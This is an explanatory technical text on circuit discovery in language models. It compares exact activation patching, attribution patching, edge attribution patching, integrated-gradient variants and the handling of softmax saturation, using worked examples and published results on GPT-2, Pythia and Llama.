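Kramár and colleagues suggest Blocks for a single prompt pair and Subsampling for a set of pairs. They also describe a shortcut that still patches one node at a time. It tests each node on one pair, fully measures only the nodes whose effects look largest, and repeats with another pair. This works if an important node has a large effect on many pairs, but it is slow to find a node that responds only to a particular name. In their experiments on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, these alternatives did better than patching every node in turn, but none did as well as a gradient estimate.

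*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* proposes CircuitLasso, a method that avoids patching altogether. It records activations during ordinary runs, then fits each component's activation as a weighted sum of earlier ones, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The remaining weights are treated as edges. On a benchmark of 16 synthetic circuits plus IOI, CircuitLasso matched the accuracy of gradient-based methods with less computation. The amount of computation still depends on the number of candidate edges, but each edge requires a step of regression instead of a run of the model. Because the method doesn't intervene on the model, an edge may connect two components that rise and fall together only because both read the same earlier signal. The paper states that it aims to map dependencies, not to measure the causal effect of each edge.

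### The time it takes to explain a circuit

Even if computation were free, someone would still have to work out what the parts of the circuit do. In the IOI study, researchers did this by hand for 26 heads, but circuits found in larger models can be far bigger. Wu and Barez searched Llama-3.2-1B for circuits that account for its answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Circuits of 5,000 edges, 1.3 per cent of the model, scored 0.6 on average, where 1 means the circuit matches the model's metric exactly. In Llama-3-8B, circuits of the same size scored about 0.4.

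If each edge took ten minutes to examine (an invented figure), a person would need more than 800 hours to go through the circuit for one question. Nobody would examine every edge separately, since edges fall into groups and many carry similar information. But the IOI study's approach of designing a test by hand for each guess is clearly impractical for thousands of edges. Better search can also help by finding smaller circuits. The standard gradient method that Wu and Barez started from needed about 200,000 edges to reach the score their method reached with 5,000.

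It is also unclear which circuit a person should explain. For one IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one from the prompt itself, five from reworded versions, and one averaged over 1,000 prompts. Only 66 edges appeared in all seven. Wu and Barez reasonably take this overlap as evidence of a shared core, but anyone who explained just one of the circuits would spend most of their time on edges missing from at least one of the others.

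Some researchers try to save human effort by using sparse autoencoder features as the components of a circuit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as sports, so it is easier to label than a neuron. But the longer list makes the search bigger. If each location has ten times as many features as neurons, there are a hundred times as many possible edges between two locations.

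The increase in nodes may not matter for a single pair of prompts, because patching a feature that is inactive on both does nothing. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features for every 500 neurons, which would leave 20 to 50 times fewer nodes to patch than patching neurons would. They call it an open question whether features can stay that sparse in the largest models without losing too much of the original activation. The reduction is also smaller in a search over many prompts, since different features are active on each.

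### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A full sweep takes a lot of compute, but the amount grows only as a modest power of the model's size, while the number of possible circuits grows exponentially. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets of heads, so nobody can find the smallest faithful set by trying them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, for most versions of the problem, a cleverer algorithm very probably cannot avoid this exponential growth.

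Their proofs concern MLPs with single neurons as components. A circuit is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. The table shows some of their results. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that stays fast as the input grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones whose solutions are quick to check.

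| Problem | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Harder than NP-complete, as far as anyone knows |
| Find a set below a given size whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a set below a given size whose patched values produce a target output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size from which nothing can be removed | Open | Open |
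| Find a sufficient circuit of any size with one neuron known to be essential | Fast | Open |

Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a sufficient circuit remains hard even if the network is shallow and the circuit is small. So even if circuits are small, as researchers often assume, sufficient ones probably aren't easy to find. There is also probably no fast algorithm that guarantees a sufficient circuit whose size is within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

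The last row of the table describes the kind of circuit a fast algorithm can find. The algorithm removes neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restores the last one it removed. The remaining circuit is sufficient and the restored neuron is essential to it, but any of the others may do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding such circuits and unlikely to solve the harder problems, because it runs in polynomial time. They give this as one reason why its circuits can contain parts that do nothing and why its performance varies so much from task to task.

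Testing whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of components from the whole model is hard, but the test becomes manageable if the researcher limits it to a chosen set of components. The number of combinations then grows exponentially with the size of the set and does not depend on the size of the model. For 20 suspected backup heads, there are about a million combinations in GPT-2 small or in a model a thousand times larger, although each run takes more compute in the larger model.

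These are worst-case results, meaning that no fast algorithm is likely to succeed on *every* network, including networks built to be difficult. They don't establish how hard the problem is for a model trained on text, and training may produce structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often return unfaithful or needlessly large circuits. That evidence seems weak to me, since a crude method can also fail on an easy problem.

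NP-completeness also lets researchers translate the problem into Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Good solvers for satisfiability often handle large practical cases despite the same worst-case hardness, though a formula describing a model with billions of parameters would be enormous. Circuit researchers also usually accept a circuit that comes close to the model's behaviour on average, which is a weaker requirement than the one in the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues leave it to future work whether tolerating such errors in the output makes the search easier.

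## Attribution patching: estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching estimates the result of every patch from two runs of the model and one gradient. Nanda proposed it as a way to apply patching to large models in *Attribution Patching*, a blog post about a project he worked on at Anthropic. Earlier researchers had used similar formulas to prune neural networks, deleting the parts that contribute least.

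### From a patch to a gradient

Take one component n and treat the metric M as a function of n's activation alone. The prompt stays fixed, and everything after n recomputes. A noising patch moves the activation from its clean value, n_clean, to its corrupted value, n_corr, so the exact effect is

I(n) = M(n_corr) − M(n_clean).

Finding M(n_corr) takes a new run of the model. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by following a straight line from the clean value:

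M(n_corr) ≈ M(n_clean) + (n_corr − n_clean) · ∂M/∂n,

where ∂M/∂n is the gradient of the metric at the clean value. Subtracting M(n_clean) from both sides gives the attribution-patching estimate:

Î(n) = (n_corr − n_clean) · ∂M/∂n.

An activation is usually a vector. The gradient gives how fast the metric changes with each number in that vector, and the dot product multiplies each rate by the change in that number and adds the results. The difference between Î(n) and I(n) is the linearisation error, which is zero if the metric changes linearly between the two values.

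The same three passes supply the numbers for every component. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every n_corr, and a forward pass on the clean prompt gives every n_clean. A backward pass then works from the metric towards the input, using the chain rule to compute each value's gradient from the gradients of the later values it feeds. Training uses the same procedure to compute gradients for the weights. Since the metric is a single number, one backward pass gives the gradients for every component at every token position.

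A model with two components illustrates the arithmetic. Head A outputs a number a, and neuron B takes a as input and outputs b = a². The metric is M = 3a + b. On the clean prompt, a is 2 and b is 4, so M is 10. On the corrupted prompt, a and b are both 1, so M is 4.

The backward pass first computes the slope of the metric M with respect to b, which is 1. It then adds the slopes of A's two routes to M. The direct route has a slope of 3, and the route through B has a slope of 1 × 2a = 4 at the clean value, for a total of 7.

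| Component | Change in activation | Gradient | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 7 | −7 | −6 |
| B | −3 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The estimate for B is exact because M is linear in b. The estimate for A is too large by 1 because the slope of a² shrinks as a falls from 2 to 1, while the calculation uses the slope at a = 2 for the whole change.

Corrupting the whole prompt changes M by only −6, but the two estimates add up to −10 because A's score already includes the effect that passes through B. Nanda points out that scores add up for parts that don't feed into one another. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each token position, so a researcher can split a score into finer parts without running the model again.

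Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, counting the backward pass as two. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head separately at every position takes 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much compute. Nanda concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair to exact patching, since a sensible researcher would start with coarser components.

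### Noising or denoising

The estimate above is for noising, because it takes the gradient at the clean run and moves towards the corrupted value. To estimate denoising, the researcher takes the gradient at the corrupted run and reverses the difference:

(n_clean − n_corr) · ∂M/∂n, with the gradient at n_corr.

In the two-component model, A's gradient at the corrupted run is 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, so the denoising estimate is 5, while the exact effect is 6. Exact noising happens to give an effect of the same size here, but its estimate is 7 because the gradient is different at the clean run. Computing both estimates requires a second backward pass.

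Nanda used denoising, while Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues used noising. The choice can affect the accuracy of the estimates as well as their meaning. On IOI in a 12-billion-parameter model, Kramár and colleagues found that their estimates matched exact patching notably less well for denoising than for noising, but they have no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

### Scoring edges instead of components

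Syed and colleagues extended the method to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from a sender u to a receiver v, the score is

(u_corr − u_clean) · ∂M/∂(input of v),

with the gradient at the clean run. The formula works because the residual stream is a sum. If u's output changes by some amount and nothing else does, the input of v changes by the same amount. The gradient for u's term in the sum is therefore the gradient for the whole input, and all the edges into v share it.

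In the earlier example, the gradient at B's input is 4, so the edge from A to B scores −1 × 4 = −4. Its exact effect is −3, because b falls from 4 to 1 while A's direct contribution doesn't change. The edge from A to the output scores −3, which matches its exact effect. The two edge scores add up to −7, which is A's score as a component.

GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receivers in the graph with 32,491 edges. Scoring every edge therefore requires only one difference per sender and one gradient per receiver at each token position, plus a dot product for each edge. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, these dot products already take more computation than obtaining the differences and gradients. But a dot product still takes far less computation than a run of the model.

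To turn the scores into a circuit, Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each score, average it over the prompt pairs, and keep the k edges with the highest averages. Taking the absolute value first prevents an edge that helps on some pairs and hurts on others from averaging out to zero. Kramár and colleagues do the same for their estimates, but they define a component's true importance by averaging before taking the absolute value. A component whose effect is positive on some pairs and negative on others can therefore get a high estimate and a low true value, which an exact patch would reveal.

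EAP cannot use KL divergence, the metric Conmy and colleagues recommended for ACDC. On the unpatched clean run, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues used task-specific metrics instead.

### Where Nanda expected the estimate to work

Nanda tested attribution patching on IOI in GPT-2 small by comparing its estimates with exact patches. The estimates were good for heads, for the queries, keys, values and attention patterns inside them, and for every layer output except that of the first MLP layer. They were poor for that layer and for the residual stream, but they recovered the broad outline of the IOI circuit.

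A linear approximation is most accurate for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream at a position is a large one. Layer normalisation makes this worse because it rescales the stream to a fixed length, so a tiny change along the stream's current direction has no effect on what the next layer receives. The gradient therefore has no component in that direction, even though a large patch can change the stream's direction. Nanda had expected patches of the stream near the last layer to be almost perfectly linear, but found that layer normalisation made them much less so. He suggests treating the scaling factor as a constant in the backward pass. In a toy calculation, Kramár and colleagues found that this usually helps when the clean and corrupted vectors point in very different directions and can hurt when the two vectors are close.

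The first MLP layer in GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the embedding, so later layers use its output much as they would the token itself. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect the model to respond smoothly to a value halfway between two of them.

Nanda used these results and general reasoning to guess where the method would work on other tasks, though he calls the guesses speculation with limited evidence. He expected good estimates near the end of a circuit, where few nonlinear steps remain before the metric, in circuits that mostly move information between positions through attention heads, and for patches that change an attention weight moderately, such as from 0.3 to 0.7. He expected poor estimates at the embeddings, in circuits that rely heavily on MLP layers, and in the early layers of circuits with many steps. He also expected poor estimates when attention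 weights are close to 0 or 1, and when an effect appears only if several activations change together.

He advised using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and more rigorous methods to test them. A researcher might patch the highest-scoring components exactly, or use causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis by replacing every activation that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is correct.

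### Edge attribution patching against ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits had already been found by hand. IOI and Greater-Than use GPT-2 small. Docstring uses a four-layer transformer without MLP layers that completes function descriptions in Python code. They scored both methods by the area under the curve, as Conmy and colleagues had done.

EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. Averaged over the tasks, EAP came first. It needed only three passes per prompt pair. (Syed and colleagues describe ACDC's passes as growing exponentially with the number of components. ACDC tests each edge once, so the growth is closer to quadratic.)

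On IOI, only six edges from outside the hand-made circuit had absolute scores above 0.25. The signs of the scores also matched Wang and colleagues' account of the heads. Edges leaving the name movers scored mostly negative, since corrupting them lowers the logit difference, and edges leaving the negative name movers scored mostly positive. ACDC had missed the negative name movers when using logit difference as its metric, but EAP ranks edges by absolute score, so it can include connections that work against the right answer.

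EAP did well even though its estimates agreed only weakly with the exact effects. Syed and colleagues compared the two on Docstring, the only task where they could feasibly patch every edge exactly. The R² was 0.27, meaning that a straight-line fit to one set of scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

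The slope is poor evidence for that conclusion. In an ordinary fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so a slope near 0.5 implies that the exact and estimated scores have nearly the same spread. The weak correlation alone would produce that slope. Attribution patching did clearly overestimate a few edges, most of which leave the embeddings.

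EAP can do well on this benchmark even if its scores are inaccurate, because the benchmark only checks whether circuit edges rank above other edges. The benchmark also inherits the mistakes in hand-made circuits, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. All three tasks used small models, so the results could not show whether the estimate is accurate in the larger models it was meant for.

On Docstring, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first, then ACDC.

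### Testing the estimate against exact patches

Kramár and colleagues used exact patching as the ground truth instead of hand-made circuits. In experiments on Pythia, a family of openly released models, they measured the exact effect of every component, separately at every token position, on the log probability of the correct next token. The components were MLP neurons in some experiments and the query, key, value and output of each attention head in others.

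| Test set | Prompt pairs | What they scored |
|---|---|---|
| City and country: "Barcelona" followed by "Spain", against "Beijing" and "China" | 1 | Neurons |
| An IOI sentence | 1 | Attention heads' parts |
| Two unrelated passages of ordinary text | 1 | Both |
| IOI with six names | 120 | Attention heads' parts |
| Choosing "a" or "an" before an object | 100 | Neurons |

The pair of unrelated passages tests whether the estimate depends on carefully matched prompts. Nearly all of the model's activations differ between the two passages, so the patches are much less targeted than in a typical circuit study.

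For each method, Kramár and colleagues counted how many forward passes it takes to find and verify the K nodes with the largest true effects. The count includes the compute used for the estimates, plus one pass for each node patched exactly, going down the method's ranking until all K are found. A perfect ranking would need only K exact patches. One badly ranked node can account for most of the total. If a method places nine of the ten most important nodes at the top but ranks the other one 5,000th, finding all ten takes 5,000 exact patches.

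By this measure, attribution patching beat all the exact searches described earlier. A repaired version, AtP\*, which recalculates attention weights exactly and guards against cancelling effects, did better still. The results on the unrelated passages were only somewhat worse. When Kramár and colleagues relaxed the target to 90 per cent of the top nodes, the search in the 12-billion-parameter model took less computation, which showed that only a small minority of important nodes had been missed.

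These experiments evaluate the ranking, not the size of the errors. Kramár and colleagues did not report how closely the estimates match the exact effects, or how often a high-scoring node turns out to be unimportant. They tested only one family of models, and say they cannot rule out different behaviour in other families or in the largest models. They are less confident in the estimate for whole layers, where a patch makes a bigger change, and suggest ordinary patching there.

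### Screen, verify, then look for what was missed

Researchers can combine the cheap estimate with exact patching:

1. Estimate the effect of every node with attribution patching.
2. Sort the nodes by the absolute value of the estimate.
3. Patch the top K nodes exactly and discard any whose true effect is small.
4. Patch random subsets of the remaining nodes to see how large a missed effect could be.

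For one prompt pair in Chinchilla, with its 2.7 billion neuron nodes, the first step would take about as much compute as four forward passes. Verifying the top 1,024 nodes would take another 1,024 passes. Patching every node would take roughly 2.6 million times as many passes as these two steps combined.

Each false positive wastes only one pass in the third step. But a false negative could be any of billions of low-scoring nodes, so Nanda and Kramár et al. both judge the method mainly by its false negatives.

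The fourth step applies the Subsampling method described earlier to the nodes outside the top K. If one of them has a large effect of its own, the average for the runs that patched it should differ from the average for the runs that didn't.

The test starts by assuming that a node has a true effect of at least θ, a threshold the researcher chooses, and asks whether the data contradict this. It computes

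t = (θ − |difference between the averages|) / s,

where s is the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. A large t means that a node with an effect of θ would very rarely produce such a small difference. The researcher finds the lowest θ that the data rule out for every remaining node. The conclusion then reads, for example, "with 99 per cent confidence, no remaining node has an effect above θ". The least certain node sets the bound, so the number of nodes calls for no further correction.

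Suppose the least certain node has a difference of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.02. At 99 per cent confidence, t must reach about 2.33, so the bound is 0.05 + 2.33 × 0.02, or about 0.10. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error and, if the difference stayed the same, lower the bound to about 0.07.

Kramár and colleagues tried this on the 12-billion-parameter model, where they already knew the true effects. They set aside the top 1,024 nodes and sampled from the rest. For one single prompt pair, sampling found the largest missed effect reasonably early. For one set of pairs with no large missed effect, the bound kept falling with more runs. The method takes relatively little compute for a set of pairs because each run can use a different pair, whereas verifying 1,024 nodes on all 120 IOI pairs takes 122,880 passes.

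The bound assumes that the effect of patching a subset of nodes is close to the sum of their separate effects, and that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found the second assumption mostly true on inspection. The bound also covers only each node's individual effect, so it can miss two nodes that matter only together.

Kramár and colleagues suggest skipping the random subsets if missing a few nodes is acceptable. If false positives are also acceptable, they suggest skipping the exact patches too in some cases.

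### Running times in current software

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) gives running times for CircuitKIT, which offers both EAP and ACDC. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with 256 examples for finding the circuit and 256 for testing it, EAP took 66 seconds and ACDC took 3,322. Both times include two tests of the finished circuit, so EAP's search alone is probably more than 50 times as fast as ACDC's.

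The library's default is a multi-step variant of EAP that averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted activations (integrated gradients). It took 87 seconds on the same task. Seth and colleagues also ran the variant on six models, giving one score to each whole head or MLP layer. Times ranged from 86 seconds for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than to 366 seconds for Phi-2 on IOI. Phi-2 has 2.8 billion parameters, about 23 times as many as GPT-2 small, but took about four times as long. Seth and colleagues do not name the hardware, so the times are more useful for comparing these runs than for planning new ones.

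Scoring finer units with gradients need not take much longer. In Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary EAP took 82 seconds to score 528 heads and MLP layers, and 77 seconds to score 1,179,648 neurons and individual channels of heads. The multi-step variant took 140 seconds for the first set and 147 for the second. Patching every unit exactly on 256 examples would take about 135,000 passes for the first set and 302 million for the second.

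## Saturation: when the gradient is flat where the effect is large

Attribution patching produces a false negative when the gradient at the clean run is close to zero but the patch has a large effect. A common cause is saturation, where the component feeds into a function that has levelled off. A small change in the component then has almost no effect, but a change as large as the patch moves the function's input out of the flat region. Kramár and colleagues identify saturation as one of two common sources of false negatives. The other is positive and negative effects that nearly cancel.

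### Attention over two keys

An attention head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If a query can attend to only two keys, with scores s₁ and s₂, the weight on the first is

w = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = s₁ − s₂.

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with slope w(1 − w). It is steepest at d = 0, where the two keys get equal weight, and almost flat when one key gets nearly all the weight.

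Suppose d is 8 on the clean prompt, and patching the query moves it to 0. The weight falls by 0.4997, from 0.9997 to 0.5. The slope at d = 8 is only 0.000335, so the gradient predicts a fall of 8 × 0.000335 = 0.0027, which is about 186 times too small.

An estimate that starts from the other end, as in denoising, is too large. The slope at d = 0 is 0.25, which predicts a change of 2.0. This is four times the actual change and exceeds the head's total attention of 1. The underestimate is worse, because an estimate 186 times too small can leave the component so low in the ranking that nobody ever patches it.

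When only one key changes in a longer prompt, the weight on that key is still a sigmoid of its score, and the other keys' scores determine its midpoint. Patching a query changes all of its scores at once, so the curve is more complicated but still has flat regions.

### False negatives in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues checked for saturation in Pythia-12B, using the prompt pair in which "Beijing" replaces "Barcelona". Attribution patching ranked many parts of the attention heads, especially queries and keys, far too low compared with the exact ranking. For each query and key, the researchers recorded the largest change in attention weight that the patch caused. This change was large for many of the false negatives, as expected if saturation was the cause.

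Values and head outputs don't have this problem within their own head, because the head's output is linear in the values once the attention weights are fixed.

### Recomputing the softmax exactly

Since the error at queries and keys arises in the very next step of the calculation, Kramár and colleagues compute that step exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. For queries, the procedure is as follows:

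1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the keys and attention weights. The backward pass gives the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight.
3. Match each corrupted query against the clean keys and apply the softmax. The result is the exact set of weights that the patch would produce.
4. Subtract the clean weights, multiply each difference by the gradient for that weight, and add up the products.

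The estimate for a query n is therefore

Î(n) = Σ (patched weight on key k − clean weight on key k) · ∂M/∂(weight on key k),

where the sum runs over the keys.

In the two-key example, suppose the metric rises by 4 per unit of weight on the first key and falls by 2 per unit on the second. Moving 0.4997 of the weight from the first key to the second changes the metric by −0.4997 × 4 − 0.4997 × 2, or about −3.0, whereas ordinary attribution patching would estimate −0.016.

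Keys take more work because every query from a key's position onwards can attend to that key. Changing the key alters one score for each of those queries, and each altered score changes all of that query's attention weights. For a prompt of T tokens, recalculating these weights directly for every key takes on the order of T³ operations per head.

A property of the softmax reduces this to T². When one score changes, the other weights keep their proportions to one another. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a patch lowers the first to 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8 in the same ratio of three to two, which gives 0.48 and 0.32. The new weight on the patched key therefore determines all the others. If that weight goes from w to w′, the key's effect through this query is

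(w′ − w) / (1 − w) × (g − ḡ),

where g is the metric's gradient for the weight on the patched key, and ḡ is the average of the gradients for all the keys, weighted by the clean attention. Adding this up over the queries gives the key's score.

Correcting every query and key in the model adds less than two forward passes of compute to the roughly four that attribution patching already needs. On the Barcelona pair, this correction accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives that Kramár and colleagues achieved among the attention nodes. This is better evidence of saturation than the large attention changes are, because the correction alters only the softmax step, so the false negatives it removed must have come from that step. For the parts of attention heads on a whole set of prompt pairs, they recommend attribution patching with this correction alone.

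MLP neurons can saturate too. GPT-2 and Pythia use an activation function called GELU, which is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. If a patch moves a neuron's input from −4 to 2, its output rises by 1.95, but the slope at −4 predicts a change of −0.003. Kramár and colleagues avoid this in their neuron experiments by scoring each neuron's output, which comes after the activation function.

Edges that end at a neuron have the same problem. The proposed remedy is again to use the linear estimate up to the neuron's input, compute the activation function exactly, and use the gradient from there on. This takes no extra multiplications if each neuron is its own node, but many if the graph treats a whole MLP layer as one node, because the calculation must then go through each neuron separately. However, few edges in such a graph end at MLP layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, 36 times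 as many end at queries, keys and values.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Recomputing one function works only if the researcher knows which function saturates. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) adapts a more general remedy, integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. The adapted method replaces the gradient at the clean value with the average gradient along a straight line from the clean value to the corrupted one.

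For a single component n, let α run from 0 to 1 and move n along the line

n(α) = n_clean + α(n_corr − n_clean).

At each point on the line from n_clean to n_corr, the metric M changes at a rate of (n_corr − n_clean) · ∂M/∂n. Integrating this rate along the line gives M(n_corr) − M(n_clean), the exact effect of the patch. An estimate that uses the average gradient along the line therefore has no linearisation error, however curved M is. In practice, researchers sample the gradient at a few points, which introduces some error.

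The table compares several ways of sampling on the two-key example. In the last column, the patch moves the score difference from 8 to −8, so both ends lie on plateaus.

| Where to take the gradient | Estimated fall, 8 to 0 | Estimated fall, 8 to −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value only | 0.0027 | 0.0054 |
| Corrupted value only | 2.0 | 0.0054 |
| Average of clean and corrupted values | 1.0 | 0.0054 |
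| Average at the midpoints of five equal steps | 0.4996 | 1.05 |
| Exact effect | 0.4997 | 0.9993 |

Averaging the gradient at five midpoints gives nearly the exact effect in the first case and comes within about 5 per cent in the second. Averaging it at the two ends gives twice the true effect in the first case and misses almost all of the effect in the second.

### Moving one component or the whole prompt

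The answer is guaranteed to be exact only if one component moves while every other input to the calculation stays at its clean value, so each component needs its own set of runs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that scoring heads this way with ten steps would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more. Scoring 1,024 heads takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, plus the forward passes that precede them.

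Exact patching needs only one forward pass per head, so integrated gradients are a poor way to find the total effect of a single component. They make more sense when the same runs can score many things at once. Marks and colleagues used them for sparse features, moving the activations in one attention or MLP layer at a time. Components within a layer don't feed into one another, so one set of runs can score them all. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers, 12 MLP layers and the embeddings, so five steps for each would still take 125 runs.

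Hanna and colleagues reduce this to five runs in total by moving the whole prompt. Their method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It blends the clean and corrupted prompts' token embeddings in different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and saves the gradient at every component's input. The score for an edge from u to v is

(u_corr − u_clean) · average over the blends of ∂M/∂(input of v).

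EAP-IG scores every edge in the model with one backward pass per blend, so its running time grows with the number of blends, not the number of components. With five blends, it takes about five times as long as EAP. Unlike EAP, it also works with KL divergence as the metric, because the gradient of the divergence is generally not zero on a blend.

Unlike an ordinary attribution patching score, an EAP-IG score does not estimate the effect of patching one edge alone, because blending the prompts changes the model's other activations too. Suppose the metric is p × q, where heads p and q both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching p alone takes the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. Ordinary attribution patching gets this right, because the gradient with respect to p is q, which is 1 on the clean prompt. If both outputs move steadily from 1 to 0 as the prompts blend,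 q averages 0.5 and EAP-IG gives p a score of only −0.5. The scores for p and q add up to −1, the effect of patching both.

This may help explain why, on six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those from EAP without consistently estimating the exact patching effects more accurately. Where its errors were smaller, the improvement was tiny compared with the errors. Its scores correlated with the exact ones at above 0.8 on every task, always higher than EAP's. But across all edges, EAP's ranking was closer to the exact ranking, and EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching only among roughly the top 50 edges.

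Those few edges can determine whether a circuit works at all. In the subject–verb agreement task, the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, whose output Nanda had already found hard to estimate. After Hanna and colleagues pruned components left without an input or an output, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty. EAP-IG scored the edge highly and avoided the problem.

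Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 blends and found that three were enough on the tasks they checked, though they used five to be safe. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended 20 to 300 steps for an accurate average. Hanna and colleagues suggest that fewer may be enough because finding a good circuit may not require accurate scores, or because matched prompts may produce activations that are already close together.

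Their formula also places its points unevenly, including the fully clean prompt but never the fully corrupted one. Sampling the two-key example the same way gives 0.30 with five points and 0.07 with two, while the true value is 0.50. The example is only a rough guide because it moves a score directly rather than blending prompts, but it is consistent with the poor circuit that two blends produced for Greater-Than.

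A simpler method, which averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts without using any blends, did almost as well. EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. In the two-key example, this average overestimates the effect by a factor of two when one end is saturated, but that distorts a ranking far less than an underestimate by a factor of 186. The method would still miss a component that is saturated at both ends.

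### Choosing a path that avoids the plateau

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that a straight path wastes steps on plateaus. For an edge in the IOI task, they found that the gradient stayed close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method, EAP-GP, uses the model's own gradients to choose the path.

It starts at the clean activation and measures the distance between the model's output there and its output with the corrupted activation. It then moves the activation in the direction that reduces this distance fastest, and repeats. The score for an edge is the average gradient of the metric at the points visited, multiplied by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. Each step requires an additional gradient to find the direction. The steps must also run in order, whereas EAP-IG can process all its blends in one batch.

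Plateaus make the estimate inaccurate when there are too few steps. If the score difference in the two-key example goes from 20 to −20, the weight falls by almost 1. Four of the five midpoints land where the curve is nearly flat, and the middle one lands at its steepest point, so the estimated fall is 2.0. More steps would fix this error.

But the average slope is correct only if it includes the plateaus. When the difference goes from 8 to 0, the curve is nearly flat for much of the way. If every point fell between 0 and 2.4, where the curve is steeper, the estimate would be about 1.4 instead of 0.5.

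EAP-GP has no built-in correction for this. An exact integral along a curved path multiplies each gradient by the movement at that point, but EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference. The published update rule also makes every step the same length, so the path may not end at the corrupted activation. I would therefore use its scores to rank edges, not to estimate their effects.

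Zhang and colleagues tested EAP-GP on six datasets with GPT-2 small, and extended the experiments to GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL. They report that, on the best dataset, its circuits were up to 17.7 per cent more faithful than circuits of the same size from earlier gradient methods. When compared with circuits traced by hand, its precision and recall matched or exceeded those of earlier methods. The largest model tested has 1.5 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the adaptive path helps in models of the size Kramár and colleagues studied.

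### When the softmax redistributes attention

The softmax can also hide a component without any linearisation error. Attention weights add up to 1, so lowering one score gives more weight to the other keys. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two keys that carry the same useful information. If a patch lowers the score of one, the head reads the same information from the other, and the metric doesn't change. The gradient and the exact effect are both zero. Recomputing the softmax also gives zero, because g and ḡ are equal in the formula for keys.

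This is a small case of self-repair, in which one part of the model makes up for the loss of another. Zhang and Wang report that *GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2026) showed that this redistribution systematically biases gradient-based scores. The method proposed there in response, also called GIM, is meant to find edges that make up a faithful circuit, not to predict the exact effect of patching one component.

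Zhang and Wang tested GIM on the second goal by comparing its scores for attention heads with exact patching. They averaged the error over the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. GIM did significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI, its error was 54.7 per cent in GPT-2, compared with 18.1 for attribution patching, and 30.6 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 19.8. The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2, where GIM's error was 41.4 per cent, compared with 44.1 for attribution patching.

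These results are weak evidence against GIM as a circuit-finding method. Exact patching misses a component's effect when redistribution hides it, so a method that counts the hidden effect will look worse when exact patching is the standard. But a researcher who uses GIM to choose which heads to patch should expect some high-scoring heads to have small measured effects.

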